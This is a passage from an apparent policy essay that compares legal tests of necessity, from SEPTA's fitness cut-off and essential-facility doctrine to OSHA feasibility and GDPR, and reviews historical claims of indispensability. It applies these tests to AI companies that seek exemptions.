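A case about Philadelphia's transit police illustrates the steps. In 1991 the Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority (SEPTA) began requiring applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. Over three years of testing, 643 of 1,080 men passed (59.5%), but only 10 of 83 women did (12%), according to the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*. Federal guidelines treat a test as suspect when one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of another's. The women's rate was about one-fifth of the men's, and SEPTA admitted the unequal effect.

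SEPTA then had to justify the cut-off. Running 1.5 miles in 12 minutes takes an aerobic capacity of 42.5, in millilitres of oxygen per kilogram of body weight per minute. Twenty experienced officers had estimated that the job called for a mile in full gear in just under 12 minutes, which takes a capacity of about 33.5. Paul Davis, the exercise physiologist SEPTA had hired, rejected their figure because he thought anyone could meet it. He had first set the necessary level at 50, then decided that 42.5 would be enough after he saw how few women would pass at 50.

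In *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), the Third Circuit held that a cut-off with a discriminatory effect must measure the minimum that someone needs to do the job successfully. The authority's statisticians had found that fitter officers made more arrests, but the court said this showed only that "more is better". One of the authority's own experts had testified that the same evidence would justify any cut-off at all. The court sent the case back to be reconsidered.

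A hypothetical example shows why the expert was right. Suppose applicants' capacities are spread evenly from 30 to 55, and the chance of doing the job well rises steadily from zero at 30 to 100% at 55.

| Cut-off | Average chance among those who pass | Average chance among those who fail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| 42.5 | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| 50 | 90% | 40% | 50 points |

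Wherever the employer sets the cutoff, the people above it outperform the people below it by the same amount. The gap proves that fitness matters, but doesn't establish the minimum fitness the job requires.

SEPTA won the second appeal, *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (3d Cir. 2002), by two votes to one. The majority relied on a study of twelve job standards, which people who had passed the run met 70% to 90% of the time and people who had failed it met 5% to 20% of the time. The women argued that a minimum qualification excludes only people with no chance of doing the job. The majority answered that a minimum qualification identifies people "likely to be able to do the job", and that a success rate of 5% to 20% was too low for police officers. The judges also noted that nearly all the women who trained for the run could pass it after a moderate amount of training.

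The majority's definition is sensible, but the evidence for having a cut-off was stronger than the evidence for this one. The 5% to 20% is an average for everyone who failed, including the least fit, while a lower cut-off would add only people just below the current one. In the invented example, someone with a capacity of 42 has a 48% chance, about twice the average for those who fail. SEPTA also had better evidence that it never examined. Many serving officers had failed the same fitness standard, and SEPTA had promoted and commended some of them without checking whether they did the job worse. Because of a clerical error, it had also hired a woman who failed the run, and she went on to win commendations and teach defensive tactics.

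AI companies often argue that more is better. More data, more electricity and fewer delays do produce better models, but that reasoning would justify any amount of each. A transit officer's job has a fixed minimum standard, but a race doesn't, because a competitor has to be better than its rival. The nearest equivalent is whatever keeps the country ahead. A developer that relies on the race should therefore say how much of the four-to-nine-month lead it expects the country to lose without the exemption.

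### Washington stops asking for proof

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal effects alone, and that September the EEOC moved to close its pending complaints of this kind. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) went further, advising that the EEOC's reading of the law was unconstitutional. According to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026), the opinion requires little of employers to show business necessity, requires strict proof that the practice caused the disparity, and leaves workers to identify an equally effective alternative. The National Law Review explains that workers, not employers, would have to prove that a practice was unreasonable.

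This is close to *Wards Cove*, which Congress passed the 1991 act to undo. The department answers that the Constitution limits what Congress can do, and that employers who fear liability will protect themselves by hiring according to race. The second point is a reasonable worry about any rule based on pass rates. The Third Circuit considered it in 1999 and replied that an employer could keep any cut-off it justified, however unequal the results.

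The EEOC has since withdrawn much of its advice. At the end of June it rescinded two documents nearly 40 years old (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026), and in October it voted to rescind its guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). It has also sent the White House a plan to withdraw its long-standing guidelines on hiring tests (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

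The statute hasn't changed. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't end private lawsuits or claims under state law, and courts don't have to follow it, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An employer that faces a private suit must still prove business necessity unless judges adopt the department's view. But employers are now less likely to face a suit. In the Philadelphia case, the department sued alongside the women, and it took two hearings and five years to reach a result. Workers in the same position today would have to sue without the department, and the employer's burden of proof protects them only if someone can afford to bring the case.

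### When a rival owns what you need

Competition law sometimes lets a company use something a rival owns, if the company can show that it couldn't compete otherwise. A developer that wants to use copyrighted work for free is in a similar position, because it also wants the law to take away the owner's right to refuse.

In the 1970s the American company MCI sold long-distance telephone calls, but it needed the local networks of AT&T, the national telephone monopoly, to reach its customers. AT&T refused some of the connections, and MCI sued. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a federal appeals court in Chicago set out four things that MCI had to prove:

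1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has refused to let the competitor use it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide access.

MCI succeeded, because building a second set of local telephone lines would have made no economic sense. But the judges ordered a new trial on damages, and the award fell from $600 million to about $38 million, before the automatic tripling in such cases. A company can be right that it needs something and still greatly exaggerate what it lost without it. The Supreme Court has never endorsed the doctrine, as it noted in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004).

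The European Court of Justice set a stricter test in *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper with 3.6% of the country's daily circulation. Its much larger rival, Mediaprint, ran the only nationwide service that delivered papers to people's homes early in the morning, and Bronner wanted to pay to use it. The court held that Mediaprint had to let him in only if three conditions were met: the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from him, the refusal had no objective justification, and the service was indispensable because no actual or potential substitute existed. The service was not indispensable, because Bronner could sell his paper by post and in shops and kiosks, even if those were less convenient.

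Bronner also couldn't rely on his paper being too small to support its own delivery service. He had to show that a second service would be uneconomic even for a publisher with a circulation as large as Mediaprint's. Applied to AI, this test would defeat the argument that start-ups need free data because they can't afford licences, as long as a company of Google's size could afford them. That is harsh on small companies, and a legislature that cares about new entrants may well want a softer rule. But an exemption meant to help small firms can be limited to them.

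The same court narrowed *Bronner* in February 2025. Enel, an Italian energy company, had an app for finding and booking charging points for electric cars, and Google refused to make it work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's screen. Italy's competition authority fined Google just over €102 million. Google argued that access couldn't be indispensable, since drivers could still use the app on their phones. The court held that Enel didn't have to prove indispensability, because Google had built Android Auto for other companies' apps as well as its own. It was enough that access would make the app more attractive to consumers. Google could still refuse if access was technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security, and it could charge a fair fee.

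So a company must prove a stronger need when the owner would give up more by sharing. Mediaprint had built its service for itself, and a duty to share it would have discouraged anyone from building another. Google lost much less by admitting one more app to a platform that already depended on apps. By this reasoning, a developer could use text that its owner already licenses to other AI companies on a weaker showing of need than text that its owner has kept from all of them, though it would still have to pay.

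### Companies that say they will fail

A company that is about to collapse can sometimes merge with a competitor even though the merger would normally be illegal. The reasoning is that if the company and its factories would disappear anyway, competition will be no worse with the merger than without it.

Companies that defend a merger by arguing that one of them is failing have to prove it. The US merger guidelines of 2023 set three conditions: the company can't pay its debts in the near future, it has little or no prospect of recovering through bankruptcy, and it has tried in good faith and failed to find another buyer that would keep its assets in the market with less harm to competition. Any offer above what the assets would sell for outside the market counts as reasonable, so an owner who turns down a less harmful buyer because a dominant rival will pay more can't use the defence. In *Citizen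 Publishing* (1969), the Supreme Court rejected the defence of two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, that had merged their businesses. One had been losing money, but its owners weren't close to shutting it and hadn't tried to sell it. Congress passed a law the next year to protect such arrangements between newspapers.

European regulators use a similar test, and different evidence led them to opposite decisions on one merger. In January 2011 the European Commission blocked Aegean Airlines from merging with its main Greek competitor, Olympic. In October 2013 it approved the purchase because by then Olympic was going to close and no other credible buyer existed, even though the merger's effect on Aegean's market share had not improved.

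Claims of imminent failure can also go out of date quickly. In April 2020 Britain's competition authority provisionally approved Amazon's investment in Deliveroo, a food delivery company, because Deliveroo had said the pandemic would put it out of business without the money. By June people were ordering more food at home and Deliveroo's finances had recovered. The authority withdrew that reasoning but approved the deal on the separate ground that a 16% stake would do little harm. Deliveroo may have been sincere in April, but a final decision then would have relied on a forecast that was out of date about ten weeks later.

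Few AI companies asking for exemptions have offered evidence of this kind. A start-up that says licences would bankrupt it could show its accounts, its attempts to raise money and the prices that rights holders quoted. The trade associations that called Anthropic's liability "ruinous" offered no such evidence.

### Rules that some firms won't survive

Workplace safety law protects companies differently, because the test is whether a rule is feasible for a whole industry. Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, which can leave textile workers permanently short of breath. In 1978 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set strict limits on the dust. Manufacturers challenged the limits in court, arguing that OSHA had to show that the benefits justified the cost.

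In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that OSHA didn't have to weigh the cost of protecting workers against the benefit. Congress had told the agency to protect workers' health "to the extent feasible", and Justice William Brennan took "feasible" to mean capable of being done. He reasoned that Congress had already decided that workers' health was worth the cost. The court also let stand OSHA's finding that the industry as a whole would survive, though some marginal employers might close rather than comply.

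When OSHA makes a rule, the burden of proof lies with the government. In a 1980 case about lead, a federal appeals court in Washington held that OSHA must reasonably estimate what a rule will cost and show that the rule probably won't threaten an industry's existence or competitive structure. Once the rule is in force, an employer cited for breaking it can plead that compliance was infeasible, but the employer must prove this, and also that it protected its workers in some other way or had no other way to do so.

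The test distinguishes the ruin of a company from the ruin of an industry. People who warn about AI regulation often miss this difference. A firm that can survive only by making its workers ill is passing its costs on to them. The test fits national competitiveness less well, because a legislator who cares about leading in AI would need to consider whether the country would keep its lead as well as whether the industry would survive.

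### Useful is not necessary

The GDPR, Europe's privacy law, allows a company to use personal data only on certain grounds, one of which is that the use is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. Meta relied on this ground when it combined people's activity on Facebook with their activity on Instagram, WhatsApp and other companies' websites to choose their advertisements. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Meta to stop combining this data without users' consent.

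In *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the European Court of Justice held that data use is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" to the main thing the contract provides. The company has to show that it couldn't provide that thing without the data use and that no workable, less intrusive alternative exists. It doesn't matter whether the contract mentions the data use or whether the use is helpful. Personalised content might be useful to people on a social network, but the judges doubted that the network needed it to run.

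Meta then asked European users to choose between accepting personalised advertising and paying a monthly fee. The European Commission fined it €200 million in 2025 over an early version of that choice, but the company kept its European business, and its worldwide revenue rose from about $135 billion in 2023 to $165 billion in 2024. A company can therefore lose one legal ground for a practice without losing its business. The revenue growth isn't strong evidence that the data was unnecessary, since most users probably consented to its use.

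The same regulation can also favour an AI developer. In May 2025 a consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta relied on another ground in the GDPR, its legitimate interests, which also requires the data use to be necessary. The judges, who were deciding an urgent application, ruled for Meta and accepted that training needs huge amounts of data that nobody can reliably make anonymous. This explains Meta's need for a lot of data better than its need for these posts. Two months earlier the company had launched its chatbot in Europe with a model that hadn't been trained on European users' data. Meta's reply, that European posts would help its models understand European languages and humour, is plausible, but it would make the posts useful rather than necessary.

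### The doctrines compared

| Doctrine | Who has to prove it | How strong the need must be | Whose position counts | Do alternatives matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business necessity in hiring, 1991 act | The employer | The practice fits what the job requires; for a cut-off in *Lanning*, the minimum | The employer, in getting the job done | Yes, but the workers have to propose one |
| Essential facility, *MCI* | The company that wants access | It can't reasonably build its own | A competitor's | Yes, building its own |
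| Indispensability, *Bronner* | The company that wants access | No substitute exists, even a less convenient one | A competitor as large as the owner | Yes, including worse ones |
| Open platform, Android Auto | Whoever alleges the abuse; the owner must justify its refusal | Access makes the product more attractive | Consumers and competing apps | No |
| Failing firm | The merging companies | The company and its assets would otherwise leave the market | The market's | Yes, the company must have looked for another buyer |
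| Feasibility of a safety rule | OSHA; then any employer that pleads it can't comply | The rule would threaten the industry | The industry's | Yes, for an employer that can't comply |
| Data needed for a contract, *Meta* | The company that uses the data | The service couldn't work without it | The user's contract | Yes, any workable and less intrusive one |

The party seeking an exception to a rule usually has to prove the need for it, partly because that party has the information. Only SEPTA could test whether its unfit officers did worse, and only Deliveroo knew how much cash it had. *Wards Cove* moved the burden to the workers, but Congress moved it back to employers. OSHA carries the burden at first because it is making a new rule, not excusing someone from an old one. AI companies both oppose new rules and seek exemptions from existing ones, so who should carry the burden depends on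 which they are doing. It's fair to expect a government to show that an industry can comply with a proposed safety rule, and to expect xAI to show that it needed to run turbines without a permit.

How strong a need a company must prove depends mainly on what the other side stands to lose. Judges require the most when a company wants to take another's property or intrude on someone's private life, and less when it wants to join a platform that is already open. Alternatives matter in nearly all of these doctrines, but how hard a claimant must look for them varies. A failing company must have looked for other buyers, but an employer can wait for workers to suggest a better test, though they know far less about the job than it does. The failing-firm rule is the better model for an AI company, which can approach publishers, turbine suppliers or inspectors before it asks for an exemption and report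 their responses.

A company can't pass any of the tests by pointing to the country's position in the world. The closest provision is a separate clause in the workplace safety law that lets the government grant exemptions necessary to avoid "serious impairment of the national defense". Such an exemption can't last more than six months unless the government notifies the affected workers and gives them a chance for a hearing.

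## What happened when earlier claims of indispensability were tested?

Courts and regulators usually have to rule on a claim of necessity before anyone can know whether it is true. Later events sometimes settle the question, as when Parliament shortens the working day and the mills either close or stay open, or when a war cuts off a supplier and the factories either stop or cope. Events or investigators eventually tested seven well-known claims from the past two centuries, and some turned out to be true.

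### The last hour

In 1837 British law limited cotton mills to an average of 11½ hours a day if they employed anyone under 18, as nearly all did. Campaigners wanted to lower the limit to ten. Nassau Senior, a professor of political economy at Oxford, toured the Manchester district, talked mainly to mill-owners and told the president of the Board of Trade that a ten-hour law would be "utterly ruinous".

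In *Letters on the Factory Act*, Senior imagines a mill that sells £115,000 of goods a year. Of that, £100,000 replaces the owner's outlay, £5,000 covers wear on the machines, and £10,000 is profit. The mill works 23 half-hours a day, so each half-hour accounts for £5,000 of annual sales. Twenty of them replace the outlay, one covers wear, and the last two produce all the profit. By this reasoning, the profit would disappear if Parliament cut the working day by an hour.

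DeLong (2018), in *Nassau William Senior*, explains that Senior's mistake was to ignore that a mill running for less time uses less working capital, such as cotton and coal. Senior himself had reported that almost all the workers earned piece rates, so wages would fall with output too. Running an hour less would cut sales to £105,000, but it would also cut the outlay to about £91,300. After £5,000 for wear, the owner would keep £8,700, a 13% fall in profit. If £30,000 of the outlay was wages and the owner kept paying them in full, the profit would still be about £6,100.

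Senior also made a competitiveness argument. Three-quarters of British output went abroad, foreign mills ran for 13 hours a day or more, and he thought the foreign market, once lost, would be "irrecoverable". One mill-owner was preparing to move to the Tyrol if government inspectors got free access to the mills. Leonard Horner, the district's inspector, thought the owners had understated their profits, but even he agreed that a ten-hour day would be disastrous.

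Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act in 1847. Owners evaded it with complicated shifts until 1850, when a compromise set the day at 10½ hours, with a shorter Saturday. That made a 60-hour week, an average of ten hours a day, which was the cut Senior had feared.

The industry grew faster afterwards. *Factory Act Legislation*, Jeans's prize essay of 1892, puts cotton exports at roughly 1,000 million yards in 1850 and 2,000 million in 1860. The number of mills in Lancashire rose by 4% between 1839 and 1850, by 19% in the next six years and by 33% in the six after that. An inspector reported in 1859 that wages had risen by 12% on average since 1833 and had not fallen in any branch of the textile trade. By then Horner had also changed his mind.

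These figures refute the forecast of ruin, but they don't show that the shorter day had no economic cost. Jeans thinks free trade did far more for the industry than any factory law. Owners also ran their machines faster and gave each weaver more looms to watch, so workers bore part of the burden. Some evidence suggests that tired people produce little. In parliamentary papers of 1845, reproduced by the history site The Peel Web, an employer says he asked about 30 young women in his Manchester warehouse to work 12 hours instead of 11 and got hardly any more work from them. When he asked for 13 hours, he got less. But census returns from American factories in 1880 suggest that a 10% cut in hours reduced output, though by less than 10%. Senior was probably right that the law had an economic cost but overestimated it.

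### Vinyl chloride and lead

In January 1974 the American company B.F. Goodrich announced that workers at one of its plants had died of a rare liver cancer. They had handled vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, allowed up to 500 parts per million of the gas in air and proposed lowering the limit to no detectable amount.

A representative of Hooker Chemical said the company could not meet OSHA's proposed vinyl chloride standard and keep its plants running, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, a collection by campaigners for regulation. The industry warned that a shutdown would cost 2.2 million jobs, counting those at all the businesses that made things out of PVC. In October 1974, OSHA set a limit of 1 part per million, averaged over a working day. Manufacturers argued in court that they couldn't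 meet that limit either. The judges upheld it in January 1975, though they dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*.

The manufacturers complied within 18 months. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, compared the forecasts with the results. OSHA's own consultant had expected compliance to cost about $1 billion, but the industry spent $228 million to $278 million. The cost was lower partly because, within a year, one company was selling a "stripping" process that reduced workers' exposure and also improved PVC production. Costs rose and the industry lost a little capacity, but its finances held up. American PVC output fell in the 1975 recession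 but had passed its earlier level by the end of the decade.

Some of the worst forecasts were about the original proposal, which was stricter than the final rule, so it's unfair to judge them all by what happened at 1 part per million. But the industry had also said that 1 part per million was impossible, and nobody in the debate had foreseen the stripping process.

A rule on lead turned out differently. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50. It gave secondary smelters, which recover lead from scrap such as old batteries, five years to comply, expecting them to rebuild their plants with new technology. The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1995 that most of these smelters were still above the old limit. The only American smelter that used one of the promising new processes had gone bankrupt, and most of the others protected their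 workers with respirators and better hygiene. Few had invested as much as OSHA expected, so some may have been unwilling rather than unable to comply. Still, a prediction in 1978 that smelters wouldn't get to 50 with better equipment would have been correct.

### New York and London

In 2006, New York's financiers made a version of Senior's argument about foreign markets. Congress had passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act required companies listed in the United States to document their financial controls and have auditors check them. In November 2006 the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a group of financiers and academics, warned that 24 of the 25 largest share offerings of 2005 had taken place outside the country. Two months later the consultancy McKinsey, working for Mayor Michael Bloomberg and Senator Charles Schumer, forecast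 that New York could lose up to 60,000 jobs within five years. McKinsey presented London's lighter regulator as the model.

Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2009), in *Has New York Become Less Competitive in Global Markets*, tested the claim that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was driving business away from New York. They studied companies that listed their shares in a foreign city as well as at home between 1990 and 2005. The number of these listings had been falling in New York, but also on London's main market. The fall came from changes in the companies, not from any loss in the benefits of an American listing. Investors valued companies with a New York listing more highly than similar companies without one, both before and after the Act. A London listing earned no such premium in any year.

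Doidge and colleagues attribute the premium to the governance that comes with a New York listing. A foreign owner who submits to strict rules makes it harder to cheat small shareholders, who pay more for the shares as a result. If Doidge and colleagues are right, the rules that New York's financiers wanted to relax were part of the reason foreign companies listed there. The finance blogger Salmon contrasted the study with the two reports in a post, *Good News on New York Competitiveness*, soon after the study appeared.

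The complaint had more merit for small companies. Joseph Piotroski and Suraj Srinivasan found in 2008 that large foreign companies chose between New York and London much as before, but small ones became more likely to choose London's junior market. Regulators simplified the audit standard in 2007, and in 2010 Congress permanently excused the smallest companies from the outside audit.

The 2008 crisis mostly tested the other half of McKinsey's argument, that London had found a better way to regulate. Depositors queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock in September 2007, and a year later British taxpayers had to rescue the Royal Bank of Scotland. Parliament abolished the lighter-handed regulator in 2013. These events show that light regulation did harm that neither report weighed against its benefits. They don't vindicate the American rules, because the crisis began in American mortgage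 lending and Sarbanes-Oxley did little to prevent it.

Londoners now make the same complaint about New York. City A.M.'s *London closing in on New York despite bruising few months* reports that New York led a ranking of financial centres for the fifth year running, with 763 points to London's 744. It also reports that British companies were moving their listings to New York while officials in London rushed to loosen rules.

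### Encryption

The American software industry had better evidence when it complained about export rules in the 1990s. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon. A company could sell it at home, but the versions it shipped abroad generally had to use 40-bit keys, which were short enough that a determined attacker could try every possible key. Security officials said they needed the controls to keep reading foreign messages. Companies said the controls cost them sales and didn't keep encryption from anyone.

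The second part of the companies' claim was about the present, so people could check it. Walker (1994), who ran a computer security company, told Congress that customers could already buy similar products abroad and that other governments had not imposed similar controls. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. If they had found only a dozen weak products, the companies' argument would have failed.

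Congress had also asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for an independent study. Its 16-member committee included a former deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), as Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* notes, so critics couldn't easily dismiss it as naive about intelligence. After two years, the committee agreed with the companies on the main point. According to Tech Monitor, it said tight controls could create an opening for foreign competitors and threaten America's lead, and that companies should be able to easily export products with 56-bit keys. It did not recommend abolishing the controls.

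The industry's estimates of its losses were much less reliable than its factual claims. *Reason* repeats a forecast of up to $60 billion in lost sales by the end of the decade. The committee thought that the loss could not be measured reliably but was at least a few hundred million dollars a year. Even a correct figure for lost sales would have been a poor measure of the national cost because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* explains, other effects can raise or lower that cost. For example, engineers who don't work on encryption for export usually work on something else, which offsets some of the loss.

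In January 2000 the Clinton administration let companies export encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) reported that the new policy seemed to have satisfied the industry. Because the government relaxed the controls, nobody can know whether foreign companies would otherwise have taken the market. The controls also caused a lasting harm that few people had predicted. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak encryption that companies had built for export.

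Huang's argument that China will have AI computing power whatever Washington does has the same form as the software companies' argument. But anyone could copy encryption software at almost no cost, and mathematicians had published the methods, while a country that wants advanced chips needs factories that take years to build. To match the software companies' evidence, Huang would need a survey like the one from 1999 that counted the Chinese chips that do what Nvidia's do and are available in the quantities Chinese developers need.

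### AT&T and the Defense Department

Officials have also used national defence to protect a single company. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T, which ran most of America's telephone network, from Western Electric, which made the equipment. In 1952 Robert Lovett, the defence secretary who had sworn that a steel strike would endanger the war, asked for the suit to be postponed until the fighting in Korea ended. His successor, Charles Wilson, wrote to the attorney general in July 1953 that breaking up the company would be contrary to the nation's vital interests.

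A House antitrust subcommittee investigated a few years later and found that AT&T had drafted Wilson's letter. The letter could still have been accurate, since Western Electric was building anti-aircraft missiles and managing the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory, and a secretary of defence might well have worried about disturbing it. But the attorney general had taken the letter for the military's own assessment of how much it needed AT&T.

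The government settled in January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric, so nobody tested the claim about defence. But AT&T had to stay out of most other businesses and license its nearly 8,000 existing patents to American companies for free. This tested another claim that companies often make, that innovation depends on keeping exclusive rights. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared inventions that built on AT&T's patents with inventions that built on similar patents from other companies, and found a lasting increase in innovation after AT&T's patents became free. The 2017 working paper by Watzinger and colleagues put the increase at 17%, mostly from young and small companies.

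The increase came only outside telecommunications. That makes sense, because AT&T still controlled the telephone market, so a rival with free patents had few customers to sell to. The government had protected that monopoly for the sake of defence, and this limited the benefits of the settlement.

A second antitrust suit against AT&T, filed in 1974, led to a real test. In 1981 the Defense Department, under Caspar Weinberger, urged the Justice Department to drop the case, arguing that the armed forces needed one integrated network under one manager. William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, refused. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and it did so on 1 January 1984.

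The Defense Department had a real need for coordination, which the settlement addressed without preserving AT&T's monopoly. It required the new local companies to set up a single point of contact for national security and emergencies, and President Reagan created a committee of telecommunications executives to advise him on the same subject. The network went on carrying military traffic as competition in long-distance calls grew and AT&T's share fell from about 90% to little more than half by the mid-1990s.

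Weinberger's supporters can point to the later decline of AT&T's research and equipment businesses, but it is hard to blame the court settlement that broke up the company in 1984 for more than part of it. The settlement left AT&T with Western Electric, its equipment maker, and most of Bell Labs, the research arm where the transistor was invented. AT&T itself chose to spin them off in 1996. Bell Labs shrank, and the equipment business merged with a French company in 2006 and now belongs to Nokia. American officials have worried for years that the country has no big maker of mobile networks to compete with Huawei.

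### Phone records

Twenty years after the break-up, the NSA was collecting records of nearly all calls handled by certain American telephone companies. It kept the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. The government cited Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as its legal authority. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, made the programme public in June 2013. Keith Alexander, the agency's director, replied that its surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or activities around the world.

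The number also covered a second programme, under Section 702 of a different law, that collects the messages of particular foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. When senators pressed Alexander that October, he conceded that the phone records had mattered in only one or perhaps two of the cases.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could go further than outsiders because its members had security clearances, read classified files and questioned the agencies about individual investigations. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), its chairman's testimony to Congress, describes the board as an independent agency that checks whether counterterrorism programmes respect civil liberties. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome. Free Government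 Information also quotes its finding of "no instance" in which the programme directly helped to discover an unknown plot. The government's best example was a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him without the programme.

Two of the five members dissented from the recommendation to end the programme. They argued that stopping plots was too narrow a test, since investigators can also use the records to learn quickly that a foreign plot has no American branch. This is a fair argument that the programme was valuable, but a weaker one that it was necessary, because a separate review group appointed by President Obama concluded that investigators could have got the information in time with ordinary court orders.

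A year later, Common Dreams (2015) reported that the government still hadn't followed the recommendation. Congress ended bulk collection that June and let the NSA ask telephone companies for records connected to particular suspects. The replacement did little better. The NSA had already shut it down by 2020, when the board found that it had cost $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it didn't already have.

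The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported separately on Section 702 in July 2014 and took a much more favourable view of it. In about 30 of the cases the board reviewed, the programme had supplied the first lead to a previously unknown terrorist or plot. The board had concerns about the NSA's incidental collection of Americans' messages, but it did not doubt that the programme worked.

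The same officials had defended both programmes with equal conviction, and a listener in 2013 could not tell which defence was sound. The board could tell because it examined each programme separately, case by case. Its favourable report on Section 702 is good evidence that it wasn't simply hostile to surveillance.

### Dyes and optical glass

Before the First World War, Britain depended on German dyes as heavily as anyone had said. *Dyestuffs Imported*, a parliamentary answer in Hansard, shows that about 93% of the coal-tar dyes Britain imported in 1913 came from Germany and most of the rest from Switzerland. British factories made only about a fifth of the dyes the country used, and they relied on chemicals from Germany, according to Grace's Guide, an industrial history site. The imports cost around £2 million a year, but a textile trade worth perhaps £200 million a year couldn't do without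 them.

The war tested the claim. Dye stocks quickly ran low, and the chemicals used to make dyes were also needed for explosives and poison gas, as the Science Museum Group's *British Dyestuffs Corporation Limited* explains. The government backed a new company, British Dyes, in 1915. Britain was also short of optical glass, which armies need for binoculars, gunsights and rangefinders. Before the war it had made about a tenth of its supply and bought most of the rest from Germany. In the summer of 1915, according to the Ministry of Munitions' official history, British officials explored buying binoculars from Germany through Switzerland. There is no good evidence that the deal went through. The main British manufacturer, Chance Brothers, raised its output many times over with help from government scientists, but this took years.

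Dyes were a tiny part of the cost of a shirt, but nobody could make a coloured shirt without them. A low price is therefore a poor guide to whether a product is necessary. The deciding question is how long the product takes to replace. A country that loses its only supplier of dyes needs another within months, but training chemists and building dye works takes years.

After the war, the dye industry asked for protection. A court ended the wartime ban on imports in December 1919, and German dyes began to return. In November 1920 an MP asked ministers to protect the industry "on grounds both of trade and national defence", and Sir Robert Horne, the president of the Board of Trade, confirmed that imports had risen very substantially (Hansard, 1920). Parliament then passed the *Dyestuffs (Import Regulation) Act 1920*, which banned imports of synthetic dyes except under licence. The ban was to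 last ten years from January 1921, and Parliament later extended it, according to WordDisk's article on the Act. Parliament also put a tariff of one third on imported optical glass in 1921, initially for five years, and later renewed it.

The protection worked in that British factories were making most of the country's dyes by the end of the 1920s. But the industry lost money for years and exported little, and Britain's textile manufacturers, who competed abroad against firms with a free choice of dyes, bore part of the cost. The war had shown that relying on one hostile supplier was dangerous, but not that a ban was the best remedy. The government could also have kept a large stock, bought more from Switzerland, as it had during the wartime restrictions (Hansard, 1920), or paid the factories directly, which would have spared the textile manufacturers that cost.

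### What the true claims had in common

The claims that held up mostly described things that already existed and could be counted. Germany already supplied the dyes, foreign companies were already selling encryption, and Section 702 had already produced leads. Senior and the plastics manufacturers instead predicted how an industry would respond to a rule, and assumed it would go on as before with less time or less gas. In the first section's terms, they left the claimant's best alternative out of the counterfactual. That alternative turned out to be faster looms in one case and a stripping process that nobody had yet sold in the other.

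That is a reason to ask how quickly the claimant could adapt, but not to ignore predictions, since a legislature often has nothing else to go on. The mills had three years between the first Act and the one that worked, and the PVC plants needed 18 months. Britain had no time to adapt in August 1914. The lead smelters had five years and failed to adapt, so a long deadline doesn't guarantee success.

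Whether someone without a stake could examine the evidence is a better guide to these claims than whether the people making them stood to gain. The software companies were right about foreign supply even though they wanted to sell software, and Horner was wrong despite having nothing to gain from a long working day. The phone-records programme lost its main justification once five people with clearances read the files, and the War Department's case for removing Japanese Americans in 1942 would probably not have survived a similar reading. AT&T's letter was effective because the attorney general didn't know who had written it.

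Even when the need was real, claimants often got the amount or the remedy wrong. The software industry's $60 billion figure was a guess, and a real shortage of dyes in 1914 became a reason to ban imports in the 1930s. A government that accepts a claim of dependence still has to decide how much relief to grant and for how long.

We can't infer from seven cases how often such claims are true. Writers remember Senior because he was so wrong, and campaigners collect quotations like Hooker Chemical's for the same reason. An author who wanted to make regulators look foolish could choose cases like the lead smelters instead. Even a careful selection would be biased, because we can test a forecast of ruin only when the government refuses the exemption, and governments are more likely to refuse when they find the forecast unconvincing. The forecasts that persuaded them, as AT&T's did in 1956, mostly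 go untested, and some of those were probably true.

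## How accurate are forecasts of what a rule will cost?

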